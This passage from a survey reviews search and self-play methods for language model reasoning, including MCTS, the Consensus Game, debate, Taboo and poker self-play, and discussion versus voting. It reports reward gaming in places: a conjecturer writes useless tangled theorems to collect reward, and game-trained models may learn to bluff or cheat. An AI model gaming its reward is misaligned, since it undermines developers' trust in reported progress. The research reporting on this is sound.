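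A simpler method, training the language model on correct solutions found by ordinary sampling with 100 samples per problem, was almost as good. The model reached 47.5% without search. On the task with the reward function, one round raised the model's reward from 0.39 to 1.87, compared with 2.53 for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method. The comparison is uneven because PPO ran for many updates. ReST-MCTS\*, which *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes, also learns from its own searches. It trains the language model on the solutions the search finds, and trains the model that scores steps on the values of the steps in those solutions.

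AlphaZero became strong by repeating its loop of search and training many times, which DeepSeek could not reproduce while developing R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company prompted its model to tag its reasoning steps, which served as moves in the search. A value model trained beforehand then guided MCTS towards answers to a collection of problems, but DeepSeek found the value model hard to improve. Because the value model guides every step of the search, its errors affect all the solutions that the language model would learn from next. Feng and colleagues had an easier task, since their search trees on GSM8K were at most eight moves deep and they ran a single round. DeepSeek wanted repeated improvement in general reasoning, and achieved it using RLVR without tree search.

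### Search over free text

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, applied MCTS to ordinary prose. PPO trains two networks, the language model and a value model that estimates the reward a partial text will eventually receive. Developers usually discard the value model, but Liu and colleagues kept it and used it to search before writing each token. As in AlphaGo Zero, each simulation takes the moves with the highest $Q + U$. Here the language model supplies the probability $P$ of each token, and the value model scores each new partial text. Unlike in AlphaGo Zero, $Q$ also includes the penalty that PPO applies when the text becomes too unlikely under the original language model. After 50 simulations (in the main experiment), the program picks a token according to the visit counts and searches again for the next one.

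In that experiment, the model has to continue a gloomy text cheerfully, or the reverse. One prompt reads "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one", and the PPO-trained model's most likely next word is "bad". The search looks a few tokens ahead and chooses "person", which leads to a positive ending. When the target was positive, a sentiment classifier rated 86.7% of the continuations as positive with search and 52.4% without it. When the target was negative, it rated 91.1% as negative with search and 65.3% without it. Human raters also preferred the search for sentiment, by 49% to 27% for positive texts and 47% to 29% for negative ones. However, they more often found the texts written without search to be on topic, which the reward didn't measure, by 44% to 37% for positive texts and 50% to 30% for negative ones.

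The comparison with best-of-N looks even more favourable, but the value model's pick from 50 samples was positive only 51.5% of the time, no better than a single sample. If about half of all samples are positive, most sets of 50 should contain many positive ones, which the value model evidently couldn't recognise. A sentiment classifier would probably have chosen much better, so the result reflects this way of choosing more than best-of-N itself.

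The gains on the other tasks were smaller. When the model had to write harmless continuations of toxic prompts, the average toxicity of the worst of 25 continuations fell from 0.188 to 0.124, compared with 0.178 for best-of-20. When it wrote background knowledge to help a second model answer commonsense questions, that model's accuracy rose from 58.7% to 59.1%. For chatbot responses, which come closest to open-ended question answering, the average reward rose from 1.72 to 1.75, and people preferred the responses generated with search by a margin of 5 points. Liu and colleagues did not run best-of-N on the last two tasks.

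The chatbot experiment also shows why the search needs a model that can evaluate unfinished text. When Liu and colleagues instead used the reward model, which had learned to score complete responses, the average reward fell to 1.70, slightly below the result without search.

Liu and colleagues roughly estimate that searching with $S$ simulations per token takes $2S$ times as long as ordinary generation, or 100 times as long for 50 simulations, although reusing parts of the tree reduces this. They also saw two difficulties in training on the search results. Building the trees takes longer than PPO's sampling, and a few dozen visits spread over so many possible tokens may give little information about which token is better.

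### How accurate the scorer has to be

Best-of-N uses the scorer only on finished answers. Tree search also uses it to decide which unfinished answers to continue, so an early scoring mistake can discard a path that would have led to a good answer. Suppose a solution has eight steps and the scorer picks a good continuation 90% of the time at each step. If its errors are independent and the search never goes back, the search gets all eight steps right 43% of the time. Real tree searches can go back, but only if the scorer eventually rates the wrong path below the alternatives.

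Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate the scorer must be. Meta's 13-billion-parameter Code Llama model wrote programs to solve GSM8K problems and database queries to answer questions in English. In the baseline, re-ranking (best-of-5), the model wrote five complete programs or queries and the scorer chose one. The tree search extended programs line by line and queries clause by clause, and judged each new step by completing the program or query and scoring the result.

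The researchers first built artificial scorers with a known error rate. Each scorer compared a program's output with the correct output, then reversed its score with a fixed probability. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the scorers were 80% accurate or less, but at 90% its results rose sharply and it began to outperform re-ranking.

They then tested language models as scorers by showing them one right and one wrong program and recording how often the right one got the higher score. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was 93.8% on GSM8K but about 76% on the database queries, and GPT-3.5's was between 64% and 72%. Running the programs and showing the scorer the output raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67.0% to 90.0% on Spider, the easier of the two query collections, and a fine-tuned Code Llama's from 69.7% to 88.5%.

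Even so, tree search did worse than re-ranking on Spider. With the fine-tuned scorer, re-ranking produced correct queries for 70.3% of the questions and tree search for 67.5%, compared with 62.3% for a single answer. A perfect scorer would have raised re-ranking only to 71.0% but tree search to 76.2%. On the harder collection, tree search took 266 seconds per question and re-ranking took 16. The scorer caused at least half of tree search's failures on questions that re-ranking got right. When it gave a wrong partial program a high score, the search kept building on that program and hardly tried anything else.

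The 90% threshold applies to this search design and these tasks, and the scorers were models from 2023. GPT-4 Turbo, the only one above the threshold on GSM8K without help, was too expensive for the full comparison. But the scorers could run the program and look at the output, an advantage that a judge of essays lacks.

### AlphaProof and the proof checker

In formal mathematics, finished answers can be scored without error. AlphaProof, a system from DeepMind, writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a checker verifies every step. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes its search as a tree in which each position is the current state of the proof, including what remains to be proved, and each move is a tactic, a command that changes this state. Some tactics split a goal into parts. Proof by induction, for example, requires a starting case and a step from each case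 to the next. The tree represents such a split with an "AND node", and the search has to prove every part. As in AlphaZero, the visit counts at the end of the search provide improved move probabilities.

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) explains that the reward in this kind of theorem proving is usually a plain yes or no for the completed proof. AlphaProof also has a value network in the style of AlphaZero, which can be wrong about an unfinished proof, but such errors only waste time and can't cause a false proof to be accepted. AlphaProof can also train on a single hard problem while trying to solve it. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry program, it reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. According to *Aristotle* (2025), it combines reasoning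 in ordinary language with a proof search that Lean verifies.

The same loop that failed for DeepSeek in general reasoning therefore worked where moves are exactly defined and a program can check the result. The checker guarantees only that the proof is valid for the formal statement. Somebody still has to translate the problem into Lean correctly, and a question such as whether rent control is wise can't be translated this way.

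### Comparisons at equal compute

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) points out that, in theory, ordinary sampling could eventually find anything that tree search finds. The model could also have written any path through the tree in one go. Any benefit of tree search comes from reaching a good answer sooner. The paper cites a 2023 experiment on the Game of 24 in which tree search was nearly four times as efficient as parallel sampling.

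Later work often reports gains that come with more computation. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) notes that MCTS can solve problems that a single attempt misses, but can be significantly slower than plain sampling. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes MCTS as more accurate than best-of-N but slower. Such a result doesn't show whether best-of-N would be as accurate with a larger N. Wei and colleagues report typical gains of 10–40% in mathematics and programming, but over a single answer, which is the weakest baseline. They propose a common format for reporting compute so that readers can compare studies.

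Longer reasoning is another alternative, and it needs no scorer when the model answers. DeepSeek's move from tree search to RLVR suggests that longer reasoning can be a better use of compute, but DeepSeek published no comparison of the two at equal compute. The token-matched results of Feng and colleagues are still relevant, although they come from a small model that did not reason at length. In those results, tree search helped on puzzles where a value model can detect a dead end early, but showed no benefit on ordinary word problems.

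### The Consensus Game

Tree search needs a scorer, and a language model can score its own answers. But the same model may give an answer and then reject it when asked whether it is correct. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) treats these two ways of asking as two players, a generator and a discriminator, and looks for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own.

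The game starts from a question $x$ and a list of candidate answers, for example the options of a multiple-choice test:

1. A coin flip selects $v$, either "correct" or "incorrect". Only the generator sees it.
2. The generator picks a candidate $y$ that fits $v$, so it tries to give a wrong answer when the coin says "incorrect".
3. The discriminator sees $y$ and guesses $v$.
4. Both players score 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

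Unlike in debate, the players win or lose together. On its own, this rewards agreement on anything at all. Asked where Barack Obama was born, the players could settle on Nairobi for "correct" and Honolulu for "incorrect" and get a perfect score. Jacob and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when a player moves away from its initial strategy, which comes from the language model. For the generator, the quantity to maximise is

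$$u_G = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\sum_{y}\pi_G(y\mid x,v)\,\pi_D(v\mid x,y) \;-\; \lambda_G\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_G,\,\pi_G^{(1)}\big],$$

where $\pi_G$ and $\pi_D$ are the two strategies, $\pi_G^{(1)}$ is the generator's initial one, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The discriminator has the same payoff with its own penalty.

The players approach an equilibrium through no-regret updates. A player's regret is the difference between its total payoff and what the best single strategy would have earned in hindsight. In a no-regret method, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. After round $t$, the generator computes how strongly the discriminator has supported each answer so far, and updates its strategy:

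$$Q_G^{(t)}(y\mid x,v) = \frac{1}{2t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\pi_D^{(\tau)}(v\mid x,y),$$

$$\pi_G^{(t+1)}(y\mid x,v) \propto \exp\left\{\frac{Q_G^{(t)}(y\mid x,v)+\lambda_G\log\pi_G^{(1)}(y\mid x,v)}{1/(\eta_G t)+\lambda_G}\right\}.$$

The discriminator does the same with the roles exchanged. $\eta_G$ sets the learning rate. After many rounds the term $1/(\eta_G t)$ nearly vanishes, so the new probability is nearly proportional to the initial one times $e^{Q/\lambda}$. Jacob and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, which makes the factor $e^{10Q}$.

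Suppose the generator initially gives Honolulu a probability of 40% and Chicago 60%, while the discriminator gives Honolulu a 90% probability of being correct and Chicago 30%. If the discriminator never changed, $Q$ would be 0.45 for Honolulu and 0.15 for Chicago. The factors would then be about 90 for Honolulu and 4.5 for Chicago, and the generator's probability for Honolulu would rise to 93%. In the real procedure the discriminator also changes, and its ratings may shift towards the answer the generator rates most probable.

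None of this changes the language model or requires it to generate more text. Jacob and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds at about 40 microseconds each, or 0.2 seconds per question, then ranked the candidates by either player's final strategy. The table gives the accuracy for LLaMA-13B, an early model from Meta, when candidates are ranked by the discriminator's final strategy. The contrast column shows a method without a game, which ranks an answer by how much more likely the model is to give it when asked for a correct answer than when asked for an incorrect one. The generator's initial strategy works the same way.

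| Benchmark | Likelihood | Contrast | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (many school and university subjects) | 41.7% | 41.7% | 45.1% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 71.2% | 73.0% | 76.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 51.9% | 59.3% | 61.4% |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 47.9% | 58.9% | 62.8% |
| HHH (helpful, honest and harmless answers) | 60.2% | 57.9% | 61.1% |

Choosing answers by equilibrium scored higher than choosing them by likelihood on every benchmark in the table. On ARC-Challenge and RACE-High, though, the contrast method alone produced most of the gain, and the game added 2.1 and 3.9 points respectively. On HHH, the discriminator's initial ratings alone reached 69.2%, so seeking agreement lowered the score. Jacob and colleagues emphasise that their method raised LLaMA-7B to 58.3% on ARC-Challenge, above LLaMA-65B (56.0%) and Google's PaLM-540B (53.0%),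 but the larger models did not use the game.

On GSM8K, where the model first had to write out its solutions, the advantage almost disappeared. With 20 sampled solutions per problem, the equilibrium method reached 23.0% and majority voting 22.5%, each with a standard deviation of about half a point. Jacob and colleagues' method can recover a right answer if one of the two ways of asking the model supports it strongly enough, but if the model gives a false answer and also judges it correct when asked, the players agree on that answer from the start.

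### No-regret debate

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied no-regret methods to debate. If both debaters have low regret in a zero-sum game, their average play approaches an equilibrium, and debate relies on the hope that honesty is the best strategy at that equilibrium. But ordinary no-regret methods have to keep track of every possible argument, and the paper counts $N = 2^n$ of them for text of length $n$.

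The theory therefore assumes an oracle, a procedure that finds the best argument against everything the opponent has said so far. This isn't enough by itself, because a player who always gives the best reply to the past is predictable, and an opponent can exploit that. In general, efficient methods with such an oracle have a regret of at least the order of $\sqrt{N}$. A known algorithm, Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, solves the problem by adding random noise $r$ to the scores:

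$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x \Big\{\sum_{s=1}^{t} f_s(x) + r(x)\Big\},$$

where $f_s(x)$ is the reward that argument $x$ would have earned in round $s$. Its regret over $T$ rounds is of the order of $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. For $n = 500$, $\sqrt{N}$ is about $10^{75}$, while $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ after 10,000 rounds is about 1,900, or 0.19 per round when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The paper's main theorem extends the result to a stricter kind of regret, but zero-sum debates don't need it.

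The experiment tested only whether noise helps. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. Only the debaters saw the passage. One argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. After each of up to five rounds, the judge gave feedback and a probability for each answer. In the control condition, the debaters always chose the most probable wording. In the noisy conditions, they sampled their wording, saw the judge's probabilities with random errors (standard deviation 0.2), or both.

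With both kinds of noise, the judge chose the right answer more often than in the control condition ($p = 0.045$) and failed to choose less often ($p = 0.035$). This evidence is weak because Chen, Chen and colleagues tried three noisy conditions and used a one-sided test, and the first result would not be significant after correcting for three comparisons. The debaters also didn't run the algorithm from the theory. GPT-3.5 replaced an oracle that always finds the best argument, and five rounds are far too few for the regret bound to be meaningful. The experiment compared noisy debates only with noiseless ones, so it doesn't show whether the judge would have done as well with a single adviser.

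## Self-play in word games with rules that decide the winner

GPT-3.5 judged the debates in the no-regret experiment, and its verdicts could be wrong. Some language games don't need such a judge, because a program can determine the winner from the moves using fixed rules, like those AlphaZero relied on. But few people need a chatbot that plays Taboo or tic-tac-toe well, so the training is useful only if it also improves the model's answers to other questions.

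The term "self-play fine-tuning" usually refers to methods, discussed in *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which a model learns to tell human-written answers from its own earlier ones. Unlike self-play in word games, these methods require human answers and have no rule that picks a winner.

### Adversarial Taboo

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, introduced SPAG, a method that uses the game Adversarial Taboo. The attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it without realising. The attacker may talk about anything related to the word but may not say it. The defender tries to work out the word and may announce one guess, winning if it is right and losing if it is wrong. If nobody has won when the turns run out, the game is a tie.

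In one game, where the secret word was "momentum", the attacker asked what property keeps a ball moving in the same direction. The defender replied that it was the ball's momentum, and the attacker won. A program decides such games by checking for the word, its plural and its verb endings, but it misses some related words. When the secret word was "vaccine", a defender said "vaccination", was allowed to continue, and won by guessing the word on the next turn.

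The attacker's total reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and the defender's is the opposite. The program spreads this reward over the turns, and each turn counts 1.25 times as much as the one before, because late moves have more to do with the result. Training then goes as follows:

1. GPT-4 plays against itself, with one game for each of 30,000 common English words, and the smaller model learns to imitate the winning side.
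2. A copy of the smaller model plays both sides, with one game for each of about 50,000 words.
3. The model trains on the winner's moves from these games. A penalty keeps it close to its previous version, and ordinary instruction data helps it retain its other abilities.
4. The updated model plays the next round. Cheng and colleagues ran three rounds.

They trained LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B, two open models from 2023, and tested them on eight reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. The table gives the geometric mean of the scores.

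| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 54.2 |
| Instruction data only (best of three rounds) | 50.8 | 53.7 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.2 | 55.5 |
| Imitation, then instruction data | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| Imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.7 | 56.1 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.6 | 56.8 |

LLaMA gained 3.4 points in total, but training on imitation and instruction data without self-play already gave it 2.0. The first round of self-play beat that baseline by only 0.5 points for LLaMA and 0.3 for Baichuan. After three rounds, the lead grew to 1.4 and 1.0 points, though part of this may come from the longer training. Baichuan's score on MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge, fell from 59.0 to 57.8.

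Cheng and colleagues also tried two guessing games without competition, Twenty Questions and Guess My City. After imitation and one round of self-play, LLaMA scored 47.8 and 48.8, both below its score before any training. They see this as evidence that competition helps. However, the models played only 10,000 games of each, and city names cover far fewer topics than 50,000 common words.

### Three small games

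Cheng and colleagues trained on a stored batch of games in each round. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead updated the model continuously, so that it always played against its current self. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (poker reduced to three cards) and a negotiation game in which two players trade resources. The model writes out its reasoning before each move. For example, a Kuhn poker player who holds the jack, the lowest card, and faces a bet can work out that calling will lose two chips and folding only one. The reward comes at the end of the game, and both players' moves train the same model.

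In an unequal game, this could reward a player simply for having the better seat. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average $b$ of the results for each game $G$ and each role $p$, and reward a player only for doing better than that average:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow 0.95\,b_{G,p} + 0.05\,R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p} .$$

Training subtracts each seat's average result from the result of a game. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.4, a win in that seat counts as +0.6 instead of +1. The second player averages −0.4, so a win there counts as +1.4. Without this correction, the models stopped reasoning and wrote little more than their moves, and their accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150.

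Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on six mathematics benchmarks and two benchmarks covering science and general knowledge. As a control, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself.

| Model | Before training | Imitation of 25,000 games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
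| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play produced the best average for every model. It added between 8.0 and 10.5 points for the three base models, which had not had the usual fine-tuning, but only 2.0 and 1.4 points for the other two. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to write out reasoning and finish with an answer, which fine-tuned models already do. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, almost as high as training on all three games. Kuhn poker is probably too small a game to teach much mathematics, so it seems more likely that the training brought out abilities the model already had.

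To look for the reason the models' mathematics scores rose, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions by the kind of reasoning they contained. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These habits became more common as the scores rose, but that alone doesn't prove that the models learned them from the games or that the habits improved the scores.

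The experiments with fixed opponents are better evidence that self-play itself matters. The model played the same games with the same answer format, but against random moves, Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite instead of itself. Training against random moves collapsed, and training against the other two eventually plateaued. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, which Liu and colleagues interpret as the model exploiting a fixed opponent's weaknesses. The increase could also just reflect better play, but the benchmark gains were smaller than with self-play.

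*Stratagem* (2026) argues that training only on final results teaches tricks specific to each game, and it changes how much each recorded game counts in training. It reports gains for Qwen3-4B-Base in mathematics, general reasoning and code.

### One copy sets problems, another solves them

Self-play can also train a model directly on the kind of question it should answer. One copy, the conjecturer, invents problems, and another, the solver, tries to solve them. If the problems get harder as the solver improves, the solver always has something to learn from, even when it can't yet solve the target problems and so gets no reward from them.

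Most such methods reward the conjecturer for problems that the solver sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found that over long runs the conjecturer learns to get this reward with useless problems. In their experiments it wrote long theorems that joined many unrelated claims with "or". Such a theorem is true if any one of its claims is true, so the difficulty may lie in untangling it rather than in the mathematics. The share of these theorems rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% in the original problems, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length.

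Bailey and colleagues added a third copy, the guide, which scores the invented problems. All three copies start from a model with 7 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to write proofs in Lean. In each round:

1. For every theorem still unproved, the conjecturer writes a related but easier one.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each original and each invented theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
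3. The solver learns from its correct proofs of theorems that it solved in at most half of its attempts.
4. The conjecturer learns from the reward $R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$.

If the solver succeeds in a fraction $s$ of its attempts, $R_{\text{solve}}$ is $1 - s$. It is zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. The guide rates relevance to the unproved theorem from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundant assumptions as 0 or 1. Its score is

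$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\big(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\big),$$

or zero if the complexity is 3 or 4. A theorem with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundant assumptions scores 6. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the conjecturer's reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, before rescaling within the batch. A tangle of unrelated "or" claims should earn nothing, however well its difficulty suits the solver.

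Bailey and colleagues counted how many of 3,323 theorems the solver had proved at least once, and fitted a curve to estimate where the total would level off. The estimate was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. This gap is not much larger than the 1.1% uncertainty of the fit, but the version with the guide was also ahead throughout training. Without the guide, the conjecturer wrote more theorems that the solver could prove and learn from, but they helped the solver less with the original theorems.

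When the conjecturer had access to neither the unproved theorems nor the guide's scores, the method did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems. A conjecturer that did not learn, as in AlphaProof's training on single hard problems, did better but soon ran out of useful problems. With one common training method, the solver's attempts became nearly identical, so it solved each theorem either every time or never, and the conjecturer had almost nothing to learn from.

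After 6.3 million generated outputs, the small model had proved more of the theorems than a version with 671 billion parameters did with four attempts per theorem. The comparison is uneven because the small model had trained on these same theorems and used about 1,900 outputs per theorem. The results therefore do not measure how well the small model would do on new theorems.

The guide can misjudge problems, but it only selects which ones to practice on, and Lean still checks every proof. Bailey and colleagues wrote its instructions after seeing what went wrong with the problems in a long trial run. The guide doesn't learn, and they expect harder problems to require a guide that does. Outside formal mathematics, the conjecturer would also have to supply a way to check the answers. They suggest that an imperfect check may be enough, since people learn from problems they set themselves, but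 they did not test this.

### From winning games to answering questions

The Lean experiment trains and tests on proofs, so it doesn't depend on transfer from one skill to another, but the experiments with Taboo and poker do. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the strictest test of that transfer. It added 26 new games written by a language model to the three that Liu and colleagues used. A second model rewrote each game from its description alone, and Li and colleagues rejected the game if the two versions ever gave different results.

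Training had two stages. A smaller model first learned to imitate games that Qwen3-32B had played against itself, and then played against itself. Three controls for the first stage used the same teacher, Qwen3-32B, and the same number of training tokens. One used only the original three games. Another replaced the games with problems in logic, spatial reasoning and competition mathematics. The last kept the new games and the answer format but removed the reasoning before each move. The table gives average accuracy on 13 benchmarks.

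| Model | Before training | Moves without reasoning | Problems instead of games | Three games | All 29 games | All 29 games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 28.8% | 60.8% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 13.3% | 67.2% | 68.4% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 8.4% | 53.7% | 42.7% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 17.7% | 61.8% | 62.7% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

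For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitating the teacher's games added 17.0 points, and self-play then added 2.4. Imitating the teacher's solutions to ordinary problems, without any games, added 15.3 points. Most of the improvement therefore comes from copying a stronger model's reasoning. Training on the games did slightly better than training on the problems for three of the four models, but 5.8 points worse for Mistral-Nemo.

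The control without reasoning rules out the answer format as the source of the gains, but it also trains the model to answer without thinking, which would lower its scores anyway. Some of the gain may still come from longer reasoning, because Li and colleagues matched the amount of training text but let every model write up to 8,192 tokens per question in the tests. Length is less of a concern for Taboo, since seven of the eight benchmarks were multiple-choice and the players' messages became shorter during training.

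The gain from self-play also depends on how training estimates a player's expected result. With 29 games in hundreds of variants, a separate running average for each variant has too little data. Li and colleagues instead combine the average result of the other plays of the same game in the current batch with a prediction based on the game's rules and size. With four other plays, the two have equal weight, so an average of +0.5 and a prediction of +0.1 give an expected result of +0.3. Self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points with this method, while two of the four models trained with running averages ended slightly below where they had started.

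The second stage lacks a control run that applies RLVR, with the same compute, to the problems whose solutions the model has already imitated. This run would show whether playing games is better than practising on questions. Li and colleagues argue that these problems have no further use after imitation, but the known answers could supply the reward for RLVR.

The gains also differ by subject. After training to imitate recorded games, Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 28.5 points in logical reasoning and 18.9 in spatial reasoning and keeping track of changing situations, which the games exercise directly. It improved by 13.2 points in mathematics and 6.7 in knowledge. Using 23 families of games instead of 4 raised average accuracy from 59.1% to 63.5%, with the same number of recorded games.

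None of these experiments measured a gain on open-ended questions, because Cheng, Liu, Li and their colleagues all used benchmarks with known answers. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which has language models learn from game programs trained with self-play and MCTS, likewise tests transfer on unfamiliar games and mathematics. Better deduction might help a model answer a question about rent control, but the answer also depends on knowledge, where the gains were smallest, and on weighing evidence, which no rule can score. Training a model to win can also reward habits that would make its answers worse. Bluffing helps a player win at poker, and the attacker in Taboo wins by hiding what the conversation is about. Cheng and colleagues warn that their models may have learned to cheat or bluff, but did not test for this.

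## Discussion among copies of a model compared with voting

Copies of a model compete in the word games, but they can also cooperate to answer a question. Each copy answers, reads the others' answers and revises its own, and after a few rounds the most common answer becomes the group's answer. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, but it differs from the debate before a judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. "Discussion" is a more accurate name, because every copy tries to find the right answer, none has to defend a side, and a count of the answers replaces the judge.

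Majority voting often improves accuracy even if the copies never communicate, so a fair test of discussion must measure its effect separately from that of voting.

### The 2023 results

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had three copies of ChatGPT answer each question independently. They then put the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt and asked for an updated answer, usually for two rounds. In an example with two copies, the problem was to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly answered 595 (175 + 140 + 280), and the other answered 225. Given the correct solution, the second copy fixed the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. On its next turn, it changed its answer to 595.

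| Task | Single answer | Model reviews its own answer | Vote among three copies | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| MMLU | 63.9% | 57.7% | not reported | 71.1% |
| Facts in biographies of computer scientists | 66.0% | 68.3% | not reported | 73.8% |

On GSM8K, discussion's lead over voting was about as large as the margins of error (3.9 points for voting and 3.5 for discussion). Du and colleagues also found cases where every copy started with a wrong answer but the discussion ended on the right one, which is impossible with a vote over the first answers. The copies readily accepted each other's answers, perhaps because of their fine-tuning. Prompts that made them less likely to do so led to longer discussions and better answers.

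### Voting with the same number of answers

Three copies that each answer once and revise twice produce nine answers, but Du and colleagues compared the discussion with a vote over only three. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the GSM8K experiment with the same prompts and a version of GPT-3.5. It used all 1,319 test problems instead of 100, and the vote had as many answers as the discussion.

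| Answers written per problem | Voting | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds) |

Both methods beat a single answer, which was right 76.7% of the time, but with nine answers voting scored 5.2 points higher than discussion. Comparing the methods by number of answers even favours discussion, because it leaves out the extra work of reading the other copies' solutions for each revision.

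Huang and colleagues argue that models are poor at judging their own reasoning. When GPT-3.5 reviewed its own answers to GSM8K twice, its accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, because it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Accuracy rose to 84.3% when the researchers stopped the review as soon as the answer was right, but that requires the answer key, which some earlier claims of successful self-correction had relied on.

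Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote over three independent answers is right 64.8% of the time, because all three are right 21.6% of the time ($0.6^3$) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time ($3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4$). With nine answers, the vote is right 73.3% of the time, and with a hundred, about 97%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, and a vote over nine answers is right 26.7% of the time. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, a large vote will almost always pick the right one.

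Voting helps only on questions where the model's most common answer is right, however many votes are taken. To be more accurate than a large vote, discussion has to make the right answer the most common one on questions where it wasn't before.

### Sensitivity to settings

*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of discussion with voting and other methods on seven sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly using GPT-3.5. No method did best on all seven, even with the best settings for each dataset. Du and colleagues' discussion method scored 73% on medical questions from MMLU, compared with 78% for voting, and 27% on the difficult science questions of GPQA, compared with 24% for voting.

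Nobody knows the best settings for a new dataset in advance, so Smit and colleagues also chose each method's settings using other datasets of the same kind. With these settings, voting was one of the two best methods on medical questions. On the non-medical questions, most methods, including Du and colleagues', did worse than a single answer.

Results depended heavily on how much the debaters were told to agree. In Multi-Persona, one model (the "devil") contradicts another (the "angel") and a third picks the answer, much like debate before a judge. This method was among the weakest on medical exam questions until Smit and colleagues told the debaters to agree 90% of the time, which made it the best. On trick arithmetic questions, where the obvious answer is wrong, more disagreement worked better. The right amount of agreement seems to depend on how often the first answer is right, which a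 user doesn't know for a new question.

### Why discussion alone should not raise accuracy

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared voting with discussion, using five copies of the same model for each. Voting had the higher average score over seven benchmarks, even with a smaller budget.

| Method | Answers written | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 72.1% | 62.0% |
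| Voting | 5 | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Discussion, two rounds | 15 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Discussion, three rounds | 20 | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Discussion, five rounds | 30 | 70.5% | 67.6% |

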